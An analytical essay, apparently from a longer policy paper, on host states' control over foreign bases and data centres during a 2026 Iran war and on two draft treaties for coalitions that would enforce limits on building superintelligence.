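A host state has more control over an airbase than over a foreign data centre. It can forbid a bomber from taking off, and it will usually notice if the pilot disobeys. If an American officer used a server in Abu Dhabi to choose targets in Iran, the Emirati government would probably not know. Cloud companies do not publish who their customers are or where they keep each customer's work, and they can move that work between countries. The UAE's January promise covered its territory, but the government had no practical way to guarantee that nobody would use computers there to help with an attack.

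The law of war does not solve this problem. It may allow an attacker to strike a site with both civilian and military uses if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. As RUSI's researchers point out, the attacker can hardly judge this without knowing what the site runs. A host that wants to deny that its data centres have a military role lacks the same information.

AI could make these sites much more valuable targets. In 2025 the UAE announced a complex in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power, with OpenAI as its first tenant. Each gigawatt of AI computing costs at least $50 billion, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by the *Hindustan Times* in September 2026. At that rate, the full complex would cost at least $250 billion. OpenAI had not signed a lease by September 2026. Banks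 could move copies of their data abroad after the March strikes, but a developer that lost 100,000 advanced chips would have to find replacements.

The UAE is considering whether to spread the project across the country, build parts of it underground and protect it with interceptors, according to a Reuters report cited in BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. Suppose an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of destroying any one site. If all $250 billion is in one place, the expected loss is $25 billion. If the UAE divides it equally among five sites and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the expected loss is the same, and the chance of losing at least one site rises to 41 per cent. But the chance of losing everything falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. Dispersal therefore makes total loss much less likely, but it doesn't reduce the expected loss and gives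 the host five sites to defend.

Fortification may also alarm rivals, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned. If the UAE put a huge American-run AI complex underground to protect itself from Iranian drones, the Chinese government could not be sure that was the reason.

Amazon and Microsoft still planned to open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026, and Microsoft was building another in Abu Dhabi. A state that hosted data centres for an enforcement coalition could ask for conditions in return, such as air defences, compensation for damage, and a ban on using them to plan attacks without its consent. To protect its secrets, the member that owned the computers might refuse the ban or the inspections needed to enforce it. The host would then face much the same risks as if it hosted a foreign airbase, but would have less power to stop an operation.

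### Did hedging fail, or did it limit the damage?

Hedging did not prevent attacks. Iran fired on Saudi Arabia and the UAE even though both had repaired their relations with it and promised not to help attack it. It also fired on Oman, which had mediated.

Supporters of hedging can reply that Iran would have done even more damage to openly hostile neighbours. Oman, which had the warmest relations with Iran, suffered relatively few attacks. By 18 March Iran had fired 473 missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia and 2,041 at the UAE. But the Saudis and Emiratis had made almost the same promise a day apart, so the promise cannot explain that difference. The UAE's main cities are closer to Iran, it had recognised Israel in 2020, and it had more American technology sites to hit. Oman had no large American base. The locations of American forces and companies might therefore explain much of the pattern,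 even if Gulf diplomacy had no effect.

Good relations with Iran might not have protected the Gulf states at all. Iran could do little to stop American bombers, but it could hurt governments that had influence with Trump. It may have attacked them so that they would press him to stop, whether or not they had helped him. If so, Iran would have had reason to think the pressure worked when Trump announced in May that he had postponed a strike at their request. The target of an AI coalition could likewise retaliate against a partner that had opposed an attack, because the other members might listen to that partner.

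Hedging may therefore have limited the damage, but this is unproven. Iranian orders and target lists would be the best evidence. They might show whether commanders spared the desalination plants that supply much of the Gulf's drinking water, and whether they did so because of a government's promises or because they were saving those targets for later. Records of American flights would also help. If American aircraft secretly used Saudi or Emirati bases in the first days of the war, Iran's attacks are weak evidence of how it would treat a neighbour that kept its word.

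If hedging had been holding Iran back, its attacks on Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates should have become heavier, relative to those on Qatar and Oman, after the two countries secretly bombed it. Testing this fairly would require daily figures and adjustments for ceasefires and Iran's shrinking missile stocks. The mid-November attacks do not fit the prediction well, because Iran was then attacking mainly Bahrain. It may have been targeting American radars there, or the Saudi and Emirati strikes may have deterred it from attacking those two countries. But the Houthis were also attacking Saudi Arabia heavily, and if Iran ordered those attacks, it was punishing the Saudis indirectly.

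## Refusing bases and airspace: Britain and other European hosts

Saudi Arabia and the UAE refused American forces their bases and airspace in 2026, although both were within easy range of Iranian missiles. European governments made a similar decision from a safer distance. In February Britain refused to let American bombers attack Iran from its bases, but it agreed to limited use of them on the second day of the war. By October it was investigating a suspected Iranian plot against one of those bases.

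### What a host can refuse

A long-range air attack often needs help from several countries. A host state can ground bombers and tankers (aircraft that refuel others in flight) or withhold intelligence. A country that hosts no foreign bases can still close its airspace to aircraft heading for the target.

Basing agreements can be vague about consent. Hansard (1985), the official record of Britain's parliament, gives the text of an understanding that Clement Attlee and Harry Truman reached in 1951 and Winston Churchill endorsed a year later. It made the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments, "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". The text does not specify what happens if the governments disagree, so Britain may not have the veto that "joint decision" suggests. Nor does it specify whether a planned attack on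 a distant country counts as an emergency, and people have interpreted it differently over the years. More detailed rules may exist, but Hansard also records a defence minister's answer that most agreements on American forces in Britain are classified.

International law gives a host reason to use its veto. Under the UN definition of aggression, a state may not let another use its territory for aggression against a third. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) explains that opening a base would not necessarily make the host an aggressor, since that may require deeper involvement. But the host could still share responsibility for the attack. Drone Wars UK's *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026) describes a more general rule, under which a state can be complicit if it helps another act unlawfully and knows the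 circumstances.

A host that lets bombers refuel before an unlawful surprise attack may share responsibility if it knew about the attack, but probably does not if the visiting air force told it the bombers were on an exercise. This rule protects hosts deceived by their allies, but it may also give hosts a reason not to ask where the bombers are going. A host can face the same problem in a lawful war, because individual strikes may still break the laws of war. Human Rights Watch (2026) raised this possibility in a letter to Britain's attorney general about the use of British bases against Iran.

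### The airlift of 1973 and the raid of 1986

After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, the United States began flying weapons and supplies to Israel. Its European allies feared an Arab oil embargo, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, every ally but Portugal denied the flights landing and overflight rights. After hard bargaining, Portugal let the planes use Lajes, an airfield in the Azores about halfway along the route.

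The Air Force Historical Foundation's *October 14, 1973* reports that American aircraft delivered 22,395 tons in 567 missions, each covering 6,450 miles one way. Soviet aircraft supplying the Arab side flew only 1,700 miles. Even American supplies already stored in Europe had to go through Lajes, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Yom Kippur War*. From a depot in West Germany, that detour would have lengthened the flight from less than 2,000 miles to about 5,000, adding roughly six hours at 500 miles an hour.

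One of the two types of transport aircraft, the C-141, could not refuel in the air. MiGFlug's company blog post *The Airlift That Saved Israel in 1973* concludes that the C-141 could not have reached Israel without Lajes. The other allies' refusals therefore meant that Portugal could block much of the airlift, which put it in a strong position to bargain.

The refusals of 1986 had less effect. In April the United States blamed Libya for bombing a Berlin nightclub and decided to bomb Libya in return. Margaret Thatcher let American F-111 bombers take off from Britain, but France and Spain closed their airspace, so the bombers flew around both countries and entered the Mediterranean through the Strait of Gibraltar. An Air Force history published by the US Department of Defense puts the round trip at almost 6,000 miles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *El Dorado Canyon* puts it at 6,400 miles and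 13 hours, compared with about two hours for a normal F-111 sortie, with eight to twelve refuellings for each aircraft.

The detour added about 1,300 miles each way, which at the raid's average speed accounts for roughly five of the 13 hours. Defense Media Network reports that it also sharply increased the number of tankers the Air Force needed. The raid still went ahead because Britain had agreed and the US Navy could attack from aircraft carriers. If Thatcher had refused too, the Air Force would have had to find another base or leave the raid to the Navy.

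### Britain's two decisions

Before the 2026 war, Donald Trump asked to use RAF Fairford in Gloucestershire and Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island under British control, for an attack on Iran. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, refused. He reportedly cited international law, and several of his ministers also opposed the request. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February without the British bases.

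Starmer changed the policy the next evening. In his *PM statement on Iran* (2026), he said that Iran was firing on countries that had not attacked it, and that at least 200,000 British citizens were in the region. British jets were already intercepting some of the missiles and drones, but he argued that the only way to stop the threat was to destroy the missiles "at source". Britain would therefore let the United States use British bases for that "specific and limited defensive purpose". He added that "we all remember the mistakes of Iraq" and that Britain would not join offensive action.

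The UK Government (2026) published a summary of its legal position the same day. It relied on collective self-defence, the right to defend a state that has suffered an armed attack and asks for help. American aircraft could strike missile facilities in Iran that had been "involved in launching strikes at regional allies", provided those allies had stayed out of the fighting from the start. The government denied that this signalled any wider British involvement in the war.

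About an hour after Starmer spoke, a drone hit the runway at RAF Akrotiri, a British base on Cyprus. The following day, in his *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026), Starmer reported that it had struck within 800 yards of British personnel, without casualties. He also gave the official assessment that it had taken off before his announcement. If so, the attack could not have been retaliation for the new permission, though it might still have been a response to the British jets, which had been helping to defend the region since the war began.

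Cypriot officials complained that Britain had not warned them. Cypriot citizens live beside the runway at Akrotiri, but the base is British sovereign territory, so Cyprus had no formal power to refuse its use.

Trump complained that Britain had taken "far too much time" and that American aircraft had flown "many extra hours" as a result. *The Times* reported that Gulf governments, particularly the UAE's, also criticised the delay. The UAE had promised to stay neutral, but Iran had attacked it anyway, and it wanted American bombers to act quickly from bases elsewhere.

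It is unclear how far Starmer was giving in to Trump. Coast FM's *Starmer denies U-turn claims after giving go-ahead* quotes an ally who insisted that Washington had asked "a different question" the second time. That explanation is reasonable because Iran's attacks on the Gulf states had created a legal basis that did not exist before the war. But Chatham House thought the government also wanted to calm Trump's anger. A former British ambassador told a UK parliamentary committee that the country's defence "ultimately rests on the United States", so every government statement had to take this into account. Lending bases for a limited purpose let Starmer show some loyalty without sending British aircraft to bomb Iran.

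### From a limited permission to a threatened base

The first American bomber landed at Fairford on 6 March, and bombing missions began four days later. At a press conference on 16 March, Starmer promised, "We will not be drawn into the wider war" (Starmer, *PM remarks*, 2026). On 20 March, less than three weeks after granting the permission, ministers extended it to missile sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz (House of Commons Library, *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026*, 2026). Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, had called the original decision "a slippery slope".

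Early on the same day, Iran fired two missiles towards Diego Garcia. One fell short and the other was shot down, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that tracks debates. Iran also rejected Britain's distinction between defensive and offensive use and accused Britain of "participating in aggression".

Britain had to decide again when the ceasefire collapsed in July. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, approved renewed American use of the bases for "defensive" strikes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*. His office did not announce the decision. Turse (2026) reports in *The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War* that Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned the same month that any base used to attack Iranian territory was "a legitimate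 target".

On 27 September a farmer noticed three white vans and several masked or hooded men near Fairford. Police arrested five British men and found a large quantity of petrol but no explosive devices, according to NDTV Profit's *Iran Attack Fear?*. They arrested a sixth man in London on 1 October and later released all six on bail. That weekend the United States withdrew all 12 of its B-1 bombers from Fairford after receiving new threats. It considered the danger so urgent that some left while it was still launching tankers to support them, according to The Straits Times' *US rushes to withdraw bombers from UK airbase after new threats* (2026).

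American officials described a planned attack with several drones. On 12 October Burnham told parliament that the Revolutionary Guards had almost certainly directed the plot, according to a Reuters report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*Бърнам*). Britain imposed sanctions on two Iranians for hostile activity, while Iran denied any involvement. Burnham's government had access to secret intelligence, but the public evidence does not prove who gave the orders. In November the United States also moved aircraft from another British base, Mildenhall, after a reported Iranian threat. *Downing Street insists British air bases are safe after US aircraft moved*, in The Jewish Chronicle, reports that Burnham's office insisted the bases were safe.

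### France, Germany and Spain

Other European governments also distinguished defending the Gulf from joining the war. In the *Joint E3 Leaders’ Statement on Iran* (10 Downing Street, 2026), the leaders of Britain, France and Germany said on 1 March that they might enable "necessary and proportionate defensive action" against Iran's missiles and drones. Starmer told parliament that France and Germany were prepared to support the United States in such action.

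Spain and France both closed their airspace to the bombers in 1986. In 2026 Chatham House named both among the governments beginning to defend international law in public after the attack on Iran. So France defended international law while offering help against Iranian missiles, much as Britain did. But in early March Trump said that France had been "great" and Britain "much different from others". This suggests that he cared more about Britain's delay over its bases than about European views of the law.

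Trump publicly criticised Britain for its delay and renewed his attacks on its plan to give Mauritius sovereignty over the islands that include Diego Garcia. Washington had gone further in 2020, when it threatened a tariff on European cars in a dispute over Iran. A host that depends on the United States for its defence has to consider such penalties even if nobody has threatened them.

### Can a base be for defence only?

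Britain's rules turned on whom an Iranian missile site had attacked. The table shows what they allowed and where they were hard to apply.

| Use of a British base | Britain's position | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the first attack on Iran | Refused | Little, because Britain could see whether bombers had arrived |
| Striking missile sites that had fired at Gulf states | Allowed from 1 March | The same sites might also fire at Israel |
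| Striking missile sites that attacked ships in the strait | Allowed from 20 March | Protecting trade is a weaker case of self-defence |
| Striking missile sites that had fired only at Israel or American forces | Outside the published permission | Pilots would have to spare weapons that threatened their own side |
| Striking government buildings | Outside the published permission | Britain might not know which aircraft had hit them |

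Lawyers disagreed about how much self-defence could justify. Intercepting missiles for the Gulf states appeared lawful, according to Just Security, an American legal journal. Orakhelashvili (2026), in *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that*, notes that Britain told the UN it had requests for help from at least three Gulf states. But he argued in the University of Birmingham's *UK Government’s legal position on UK’s involvement in the Iran crisis* that attacking missile facilities inside Iran went "plainly beyond" what self-defence allowed. Starmer gave the practical reply that nobody could shoot down every Iranian missile after launch. That is a strong argument for hitting a launcher that is about to fire again, but a weaker one for hitting a depot whose missiles might be fired at any target.

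The Conservative MP Julian Lewis asked Starmer whether an airstrike on a missile battery that kept targeting British bases would be offensive or defensive (Lewis 2026, *PRIME MINISTER*). Starmer answered that his permission was lawful as collective self-defence. But a strike to protect a British base would be Britain defending itself, so his answer did not settle how the rules would classify it.

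Britain also had no obvious way to enforce its rules. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against the use of Fairford, points out that an American operations centre assigned the missions. Bombers might not receive a target until after take-off, as happened with aircraft from Fairford during the Iraq war of 2003. Allied officers sometimes hold a "red card" that lets them stop an attack by their own country's aircraft, but Drone Wars UK thought Britain was unlikely to have one for American bombers. In April the Ministry of Defence declined to comment on foreign operations, saying only that it considered permissions "on a case-by-case basis", according to Parallel Parliament's *Iran* (2026). Britain may have had private safeguards, but the ministry's statement gave parliament no way to check them.

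Even if every bomber from Fairford had obeyed the rules, Britain could still have helped the wider war. Suppose the United States needs 50 bombing missions a week against missile sites and 50 against other targets. If Fairford's bombers take over the missions against missile sites, aircraft based elsewhere can concentrate on the other targets. Iran would then suffer more strikes of both kinds, even though Britain could truthfully say it had permitted only defensive ones.

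The distinction between defence and attack worked best when Britain applied it to its own forces. Britain stayed out of the opening attack, and its aircraft intercepted missiles and drones but did not bomb Iran. The distinction limited the American bombers much less effectively, and Iran never accepted it. Chatham House had warned in the first week that Iran could not tell which strikes from British bases were meant to protect the Gulf states. A host that needs the country under attack to respect the distinction could publish the sites targeted after each mission, but the visiting air force would probably object.

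### Does refusal stop an attack?

Britain's refusal in February did not stop the war. After the withdrawal in October, the bombers could still fly against Iran from the United States, but distance limits how often they can attack. In a straight line, Fairford is about 3,000 miles from central Iran, and the B-1s' home base in South Dakota is about 7,000. At 500 miles an hour, the round trip takes 12 hours from Fairford and 28 from South Dakota.

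If each bomber also spends 12 hours on the ground between missions, 12 bombers could fly 84 missions a week from Fairford but only about 50 from South Dakota. Both figures are too high, because real missions need more maintenance and longer routes, but the difference shows how much Fairford helped the bombers fly more often. The suspected plotters could have reduced the number of missions by denying the bombers use of Fairford, without destroying any aircraft.

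A refusal is more likely to stop an operation if no other host will help. Suppose any one of five countries could provide the base an attacker needs, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all five refuse only about a third of the time. In 1973 nearly every host refused, but Portugal's consent kept the airlift going. Hosts that want to prevent an attack therefore need to refuse together, and the attacker will offer most to whichever host is still undecided.

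Delay can also matter if it gives governments time to reconsider. A five-hour detour did not change American policy in 1986, and Turkey's vote in 2003 changed the route of an invasion whose date was nearly fixed. A delay of several weeks would be more likely to produce a settlement, though it could also let the target finish its project.

### Sabotage that needs no runway

Nine days passed between Starmer's permission and the first bombing mission from Fairford, during which Britain could watch the bombers arrive and still withdraw permission. A coalition member that attacks an AI project by cyber means may need no visible preparation on anyone else's territory. Its hackers could corrupt a training run from their own offices, without needing bases or airspace that its partners could refuse.

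Some operations would still use a partner's servers, cables or spies, but its government might know as little about them as Dutch ministers reportedly knew about their own spies' part in Stuxnet. Under the rule on knowing assistance, an unwitting partner would probably not share legal responsibility for the sabotage, but the target could still trace the attack to the partner's servers and retaliate against it.

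A treaty could replace the lost veto by requiring members to approve each operation in advance. The British case suggests that approving "defensive" operations in general would not be enough, so members could approve a particular target and effect, such as disabling the cooling system of one named data centre for a week. They could also require the attacker to keep records that a partner's officer can inspect, and let that officer stop the operation if its target changes.

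A host that closes its runway physically stops bombers from taking off, whereas a treaty veto works only if the hawkish member keeps its promise to respect it. The coalition could make that promise harder to break by dividing up what an operation needs. One member might control access to the target's network and another the malware, so that neither could attack alone. This would protect each from being dragged into an attack by the other, but more people would know about the operation, and a powerful member could secretly develop the missing part itself.

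## Two draft treaties against superintelligence

Britain could consider each American request as it came, but an enforcement coalition would have to agree beforehand who may attack an AI project, on what evidence, and who helps members that suffer as a result. Two plans from late 2025 try to write such rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, based its draft on a coalition led by the United States and China. Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, designed a coalition of middle powers that could begin without either country.

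### What MIRI's draft forbids

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve in writing any run larger than a hundredth of that limit. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. The draft also restricts research, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year.

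Article II treats any unauthorised development beyond these limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A company that secretly trained a model with half the computing power used for DeepSeek-R1 would fall under this rule. Members would only have to establish how much computing power a developer had used, so they would avoid the kind of argument that METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol could cause. But the rule could also justify force against a fairly ordinary model.

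### When a member may attack

Article XII allows members to use force, which it calls "Protective Actions". Any member may act once it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is building, or is about to build, superintelligence in breach of the limits. The member may hack the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if the target is another member. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the attacker must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and it must publish a statement explaining what it is attacking and what would make it stop.

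MIRI's team bases these measures on the right of self-defence, and argues that AI could move so fast that states have to act first. Its precedents include Stuxnet and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. The team cautions that precedents show only that governments can take such actions, not that the actions work. In November 2025 the June strikes still looked like a short war with a clear end, but three months later Israel and the United States attacked Iran again.

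The main clauses affect the two fears differently.

| Clause | Fear of entrapment | Fear of abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| Article I: members assist, or do not impede, reasonable measures against projects in non-member states | Lower for most members, which can stay out; higher for hosts if refusing a runway counts as impeding | Higher for the attacker, which cannot count on help |
| Article III: the United States and China control the Executive Council | Higher for members with no vote | Higher for members that neither country values |
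| Article XII, paragraph 2: any member may act on credible evidence | Higher, because partners have no veto | Lower, because a frightened member need not wait for them |
| Article XII, paragraph 8: members do not punish a "measured" attack | Higher, because partners lose a way to restrain the attacker | Lower for the attacker |
| Article XV: a member gives 12 months' notice before leaving | Higher, because nobody can leave quickly | Lower, because partners get a long warning |

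The wording of Article I would cause trouble for a country in Britain's position. When Britain refused to let American bombers use its bases in February 2026, it made an attack harder without trying to stop it. Under the draft, the United States could call such a refusal an impediment, and Britain could answer that the attack was not a "reasonable" measure. The quickest way for them to settle this would be a complaint under Article XI, but the other government would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, and the bombers might have left by then.

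MIRI's team hopes these deadlines are short enough for members to wait for a ruling before they attack. The team also admits that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. That is true, but paragraph 8 makes acting alone easier.

### Who reviews the attack?

The Executive Council reviews every Protective Action afterwards. If it decides that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can require closer monitoring of the attacker's AI work, make the attacker give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

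At first the council would have only two members, the United States and China, and "all proactive" decisions would need the agreement of both. If a ruling against an attacker counts as proactive, either country could block one against itself or a friend, but a smaller treaty member could not. A separate version of *Article XII*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also have the council report to a conference of all the treaty's members. The November draft leaves out that step, which would at least have given a host state a place to object.

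Smaller members would also struggle to judge the evidence. The coalition's technical staff must pass everything they learn to the United States and China, but other members see sensitive material only if the council invites them to its discussions. An inspection could settle many disputes, since a member must open a suspected site within 24 hours once the council calls for one. But both powers must approve the inspection first, so a government friendly with either could hope to avoid it.

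Taiwan would be in an especially awkward position. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but MIRI's team suggests that it accept the rules without formally joining, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then host the coalition's most valuable factories but, unless a side agreement gave it more rights, could not complain under Article XI.

Any member would lose a lot by leaving. During the 12 months' notice, a departing state must remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable, and afterwards the others may still attack it if it starts a dangerous project. The American treaty with Taiwan also required a year's notice, but the United States did not have to disarm to leave. MIRI's terms would reassure a member that fears its partners will desert and start racing, but they would do little for a small state that wants to get out because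 it expects a war next month.

### The comparison with wartime alliances

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) offers an explanation of why rivals would accept such terms. It lists enemies who joined forces against a worse enemy: Athens and Sparta against Persia, Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan, and the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler. In Iraq, the United States and Iran both fought the Islamic State.

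The essay's main claim is that these coalitions, unlike NATO, existed to defeat a threat rather than deter it. MIRI expects some governments and companies to want superintelligence so badly that no threat will stop them, so the coalition has to make it impossible to build. Yet the notes to MIRI's draft call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". The two positions are compatible if the coalition deters the more cautious governments and companies and defeats the rest. But a state would want to know which purpose it was joining for, since it could hope to avoid fighting if the aim were deterrence but should expect to fight if the aim were to defeat an enemy.

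The historical examples are also less encouraging than they look, because in several of them the enemy had already invaded. Stalin left the fight against Germany to others and became Churchill's ally only after German troops crossed the Soviet border. A coalition against superintelligence would have to form before superintelligence had harmed anyone. MIRI concedes that a critic could call the threat unclear, but expects it to become clearer in time.

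Two of the essay's examples illustrate the fears it leaves aside. One is the Crimean War alliance, which Onea used to show how a weak state can pull in a reluctant protector. The other is the Holy League of 1571, in which Venice and Spain fought the Ottoman Empire. That coalition ended two years later, when Venice made a separate peace while the Ottomans were still a powerful threat.

### If some countries stay out

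Critics also ask what happens if countries outside the agreement keep working on superintelligence. MIRI answers that a coalition could still succeed if it controlled the supply of chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so outsiders would gradually lose the use of the ones they had.

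The same reply gives two reasons why members might be unreliable. Watching outsiders is expensive, especially for small countries with weak intelligence services, so they may prefer to let others pay for it. MIRI proposes that richer members share the cost and offer newcomers supervised access to computing. The danger is more serious if an outsider rushes to build superintelligence. Members that own many chips and doubt that sabotage will work may then leave the agreement and join the race, even if they trust their partners completely.

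### A coalition of middle powers

A country with no realistic chance of winning the race could ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its independence afterwards. Conjecture and ControlAI call this choice the "Vassal's Wager". The fear that the winner won't respect that independence is an extreme version of the fear of abandonment.

Their alternative is an agreement that takes effect once its members have at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Until then, members would announce their willingness to act but would not have to confront a superpower. The threshold protects early joiners from having to act alone, but not from members leaving later. If India left, the remaining members would have only about 5 per cent of the world's population.

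Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. They would agree on a series of red lines, each with its own penalty. As an outsider's AI research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. Under the plan's "escalation in unison", all members would impose each penalty together. This is meant to make the coalition predictable and to spread any retaliation across all of them.

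In extreme cases, members could go further by recognising the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claiming a right of self-defence against it. As with Hendrycks and Khoja's similar claim, members could then no longer refuse to help an ally simply because it struck first.

Automatic penalties help a member that fears being left to confront a superpower alone, because its partners have promised to act at the same time. But they increase the risk of entrapment for a member that thinks the evidence is poor. The plan concedes that economic pressure may fail once a superpower believes that superintelligence is close, because it might accept enormous losses for a chance at total victory. A country that joined to control chip exports could therefore find itself, a few years later, in a coalition considering an attack on a nuclear power.

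### Pressing members one at a time

One critic of the plan pointed out that the United States could pressure members separately and make it attractive to leave early. Suppose ten members each value membership at 10, and a superpower can do 30 in total damage. If it spreads the damage evenly, each member loses 3 and stays. If it threatens one member with all 30, that member does better to leave. The superpower then doesn't have to carry out the threat, so it can repeat it to the next member.

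One of the plan's authors called this a good point that there had been no time to address in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for defection. In the example, a penalty above 20 would keep the threatened member in. But a government that foresaw being punished whether it stayed or left might never join. The coalition could instead share the loss. If the other nine members each paid the threatened member 3, it would lose only 3 and would have no reason to leave.

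The author relied more on leaders' convictions, and argued that a leader who thinks even the best outcome of superintelligence is an American takeover of the world would be hard to bribe. In the example, a member that valued membership at 40 would stay even if the superpower singled it out. This is a reasonable answer about leaders, but European governments' convictions did not keep European companies in Iran after 2018.

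Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the plan's honesty about what it would take but thinks it is impossible to sell. He objects that it has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". He also thinks no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, and that middle powers with stretched budgets have nothing to spare for a global mission. He would rather they protected themselves against AI misuse and economic decline.

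Leicht's criticism is convincing about governments as they are now. But he adds that countries with a strong position in the chip industry have real leverage and might use it if AI threatened them badly enough, even though doing so would be "economically suicidal". A coalition formed in such a panic would have little time to agree on how to share the losses.

### One early attack and one small victim

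Both plans can be tested on the same hypothetical case. A hawkish coalition member receives a report that the target state is training a system far above the agreed limit. Its partners think the report is probably wrong, but it sabotages the data centre's power supply. To avoid fighting a strong country, the target cuts off gas to the coalition's weakest member and wipes the computers of that member's largest bank.

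Under MIRI's draft, the partners would not have to join the attack. They would also have promised not to impose sanctions in response to a "measured" Protective Action, so they could not easily punish the hawkish member until the council had ruled. The target would have promised nothing unless it belonged to the coalition. In that case it would have promised to accept a justified attack on its territory without reprisals, but it would argue that this one was not justified.

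The draft's rules on enforcement and disputes give the weakest member no right to gas, money or help with its computers. The other members may help, but they can stay silent without breaking Article XII. The draft therefore limits entrapment for most of them by letting them leave the victim without help.

The middle-power plan would demand more, because if the target had crossed a red line, every member would have to impose the matching penalty, even governments that doubted the report. Members would also need to know who could declare a breach, a question governments disputed in 2020 over snapback. If the sceptical members refused to act, the hawkish member could call them defectors, and they could accuse it of trying to drag them into an economic war.

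Joint penalties would not spread the harm by themselves either. They would give the target a reason to be angry with all the members, but the target would still choose which one to hurt, as Iran did when it fired on Oman. The members would need a fund to share the damage. If replacing the gas cost $2 billion and the victim had 1 per cent of the coalition's total income, the victim might pay $20 million and its partners the rest.

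With such a fund, the hawkish member would pay only part of the cost of its own recklessness. To address this, the coalition could compensate the victim at once and bill the attacker later if a review found the evidence too weak. That would work for gas and computers, but not for people killed by a missile, because money could not replace them.

### Would shared fear make enforcement unnecessary?

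All this matters less if states do not want to race. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who founded one of the two organisations behind the middle-power plan, ControlAI, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a "trust dilemma", in which states race only because they believe others will. They think a race would make war and the loss of control of AI more likely and would undermine liberal democracy. A state that cares most about survival should then prefer a pause, provided it can verify that its rivals have paused too.

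This depends on how much a state gains by racing alone, as an invented example shows. Two states each get 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a state that holds back while the other races gets 0. If racing alone is worth 3, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections could provide that confidence, so bombing would be unnecessary. But if racing alone is worth 5, a state does better by racing whatever the other does, and only a penalty worth more than 1 would make holding back the better choice.

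Katzke and Futerman's argument is persuasive for a government that expects to lose control of its own superintelligence, but weaker for one that thinks it can stay in control. MIRI expects some governments and companies to gamble that they can. A coalition would also have to worry about states whose beliefs about this it did not know.

Penalties may also fail because leaders often do not carry out their threats, as with Obama over Syria, Trump after Abqaiq and the Europeans' long delay over snapback. In the example above, a penalty of 5 would stop a racer that was sure to suffer it. If the racer thought the chance was only 10 per cent, the expected penalty would be 0.5, which is too small to stop it. Partners who feared entrapment might welcome such weak enforcement, but it would give the most frightened member a reason to act alone.

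### What governments agreed in 2026

The official agreements of September 2026 are far less demanding than either plan. After a summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord, which the Associated Press described as a promise by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

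Neither agreement commits a state to punish another or to defend a partner, so both raise few of the fears that MIRI's draft does. They could still be a first step, since MIRI's team suggests building up to its treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Regular talks between Washington and Beijing would be one such measure.

The incident channel might also prevent mistaken retaliation. If a Chinese training run failed suspiciously, Beijing could ask Washington about it before blaming an American ally. But Washington might not know the answer if the ally had acted without telling it. The ally, which might be the easiest country for China to punish, would have no part in the conversation.
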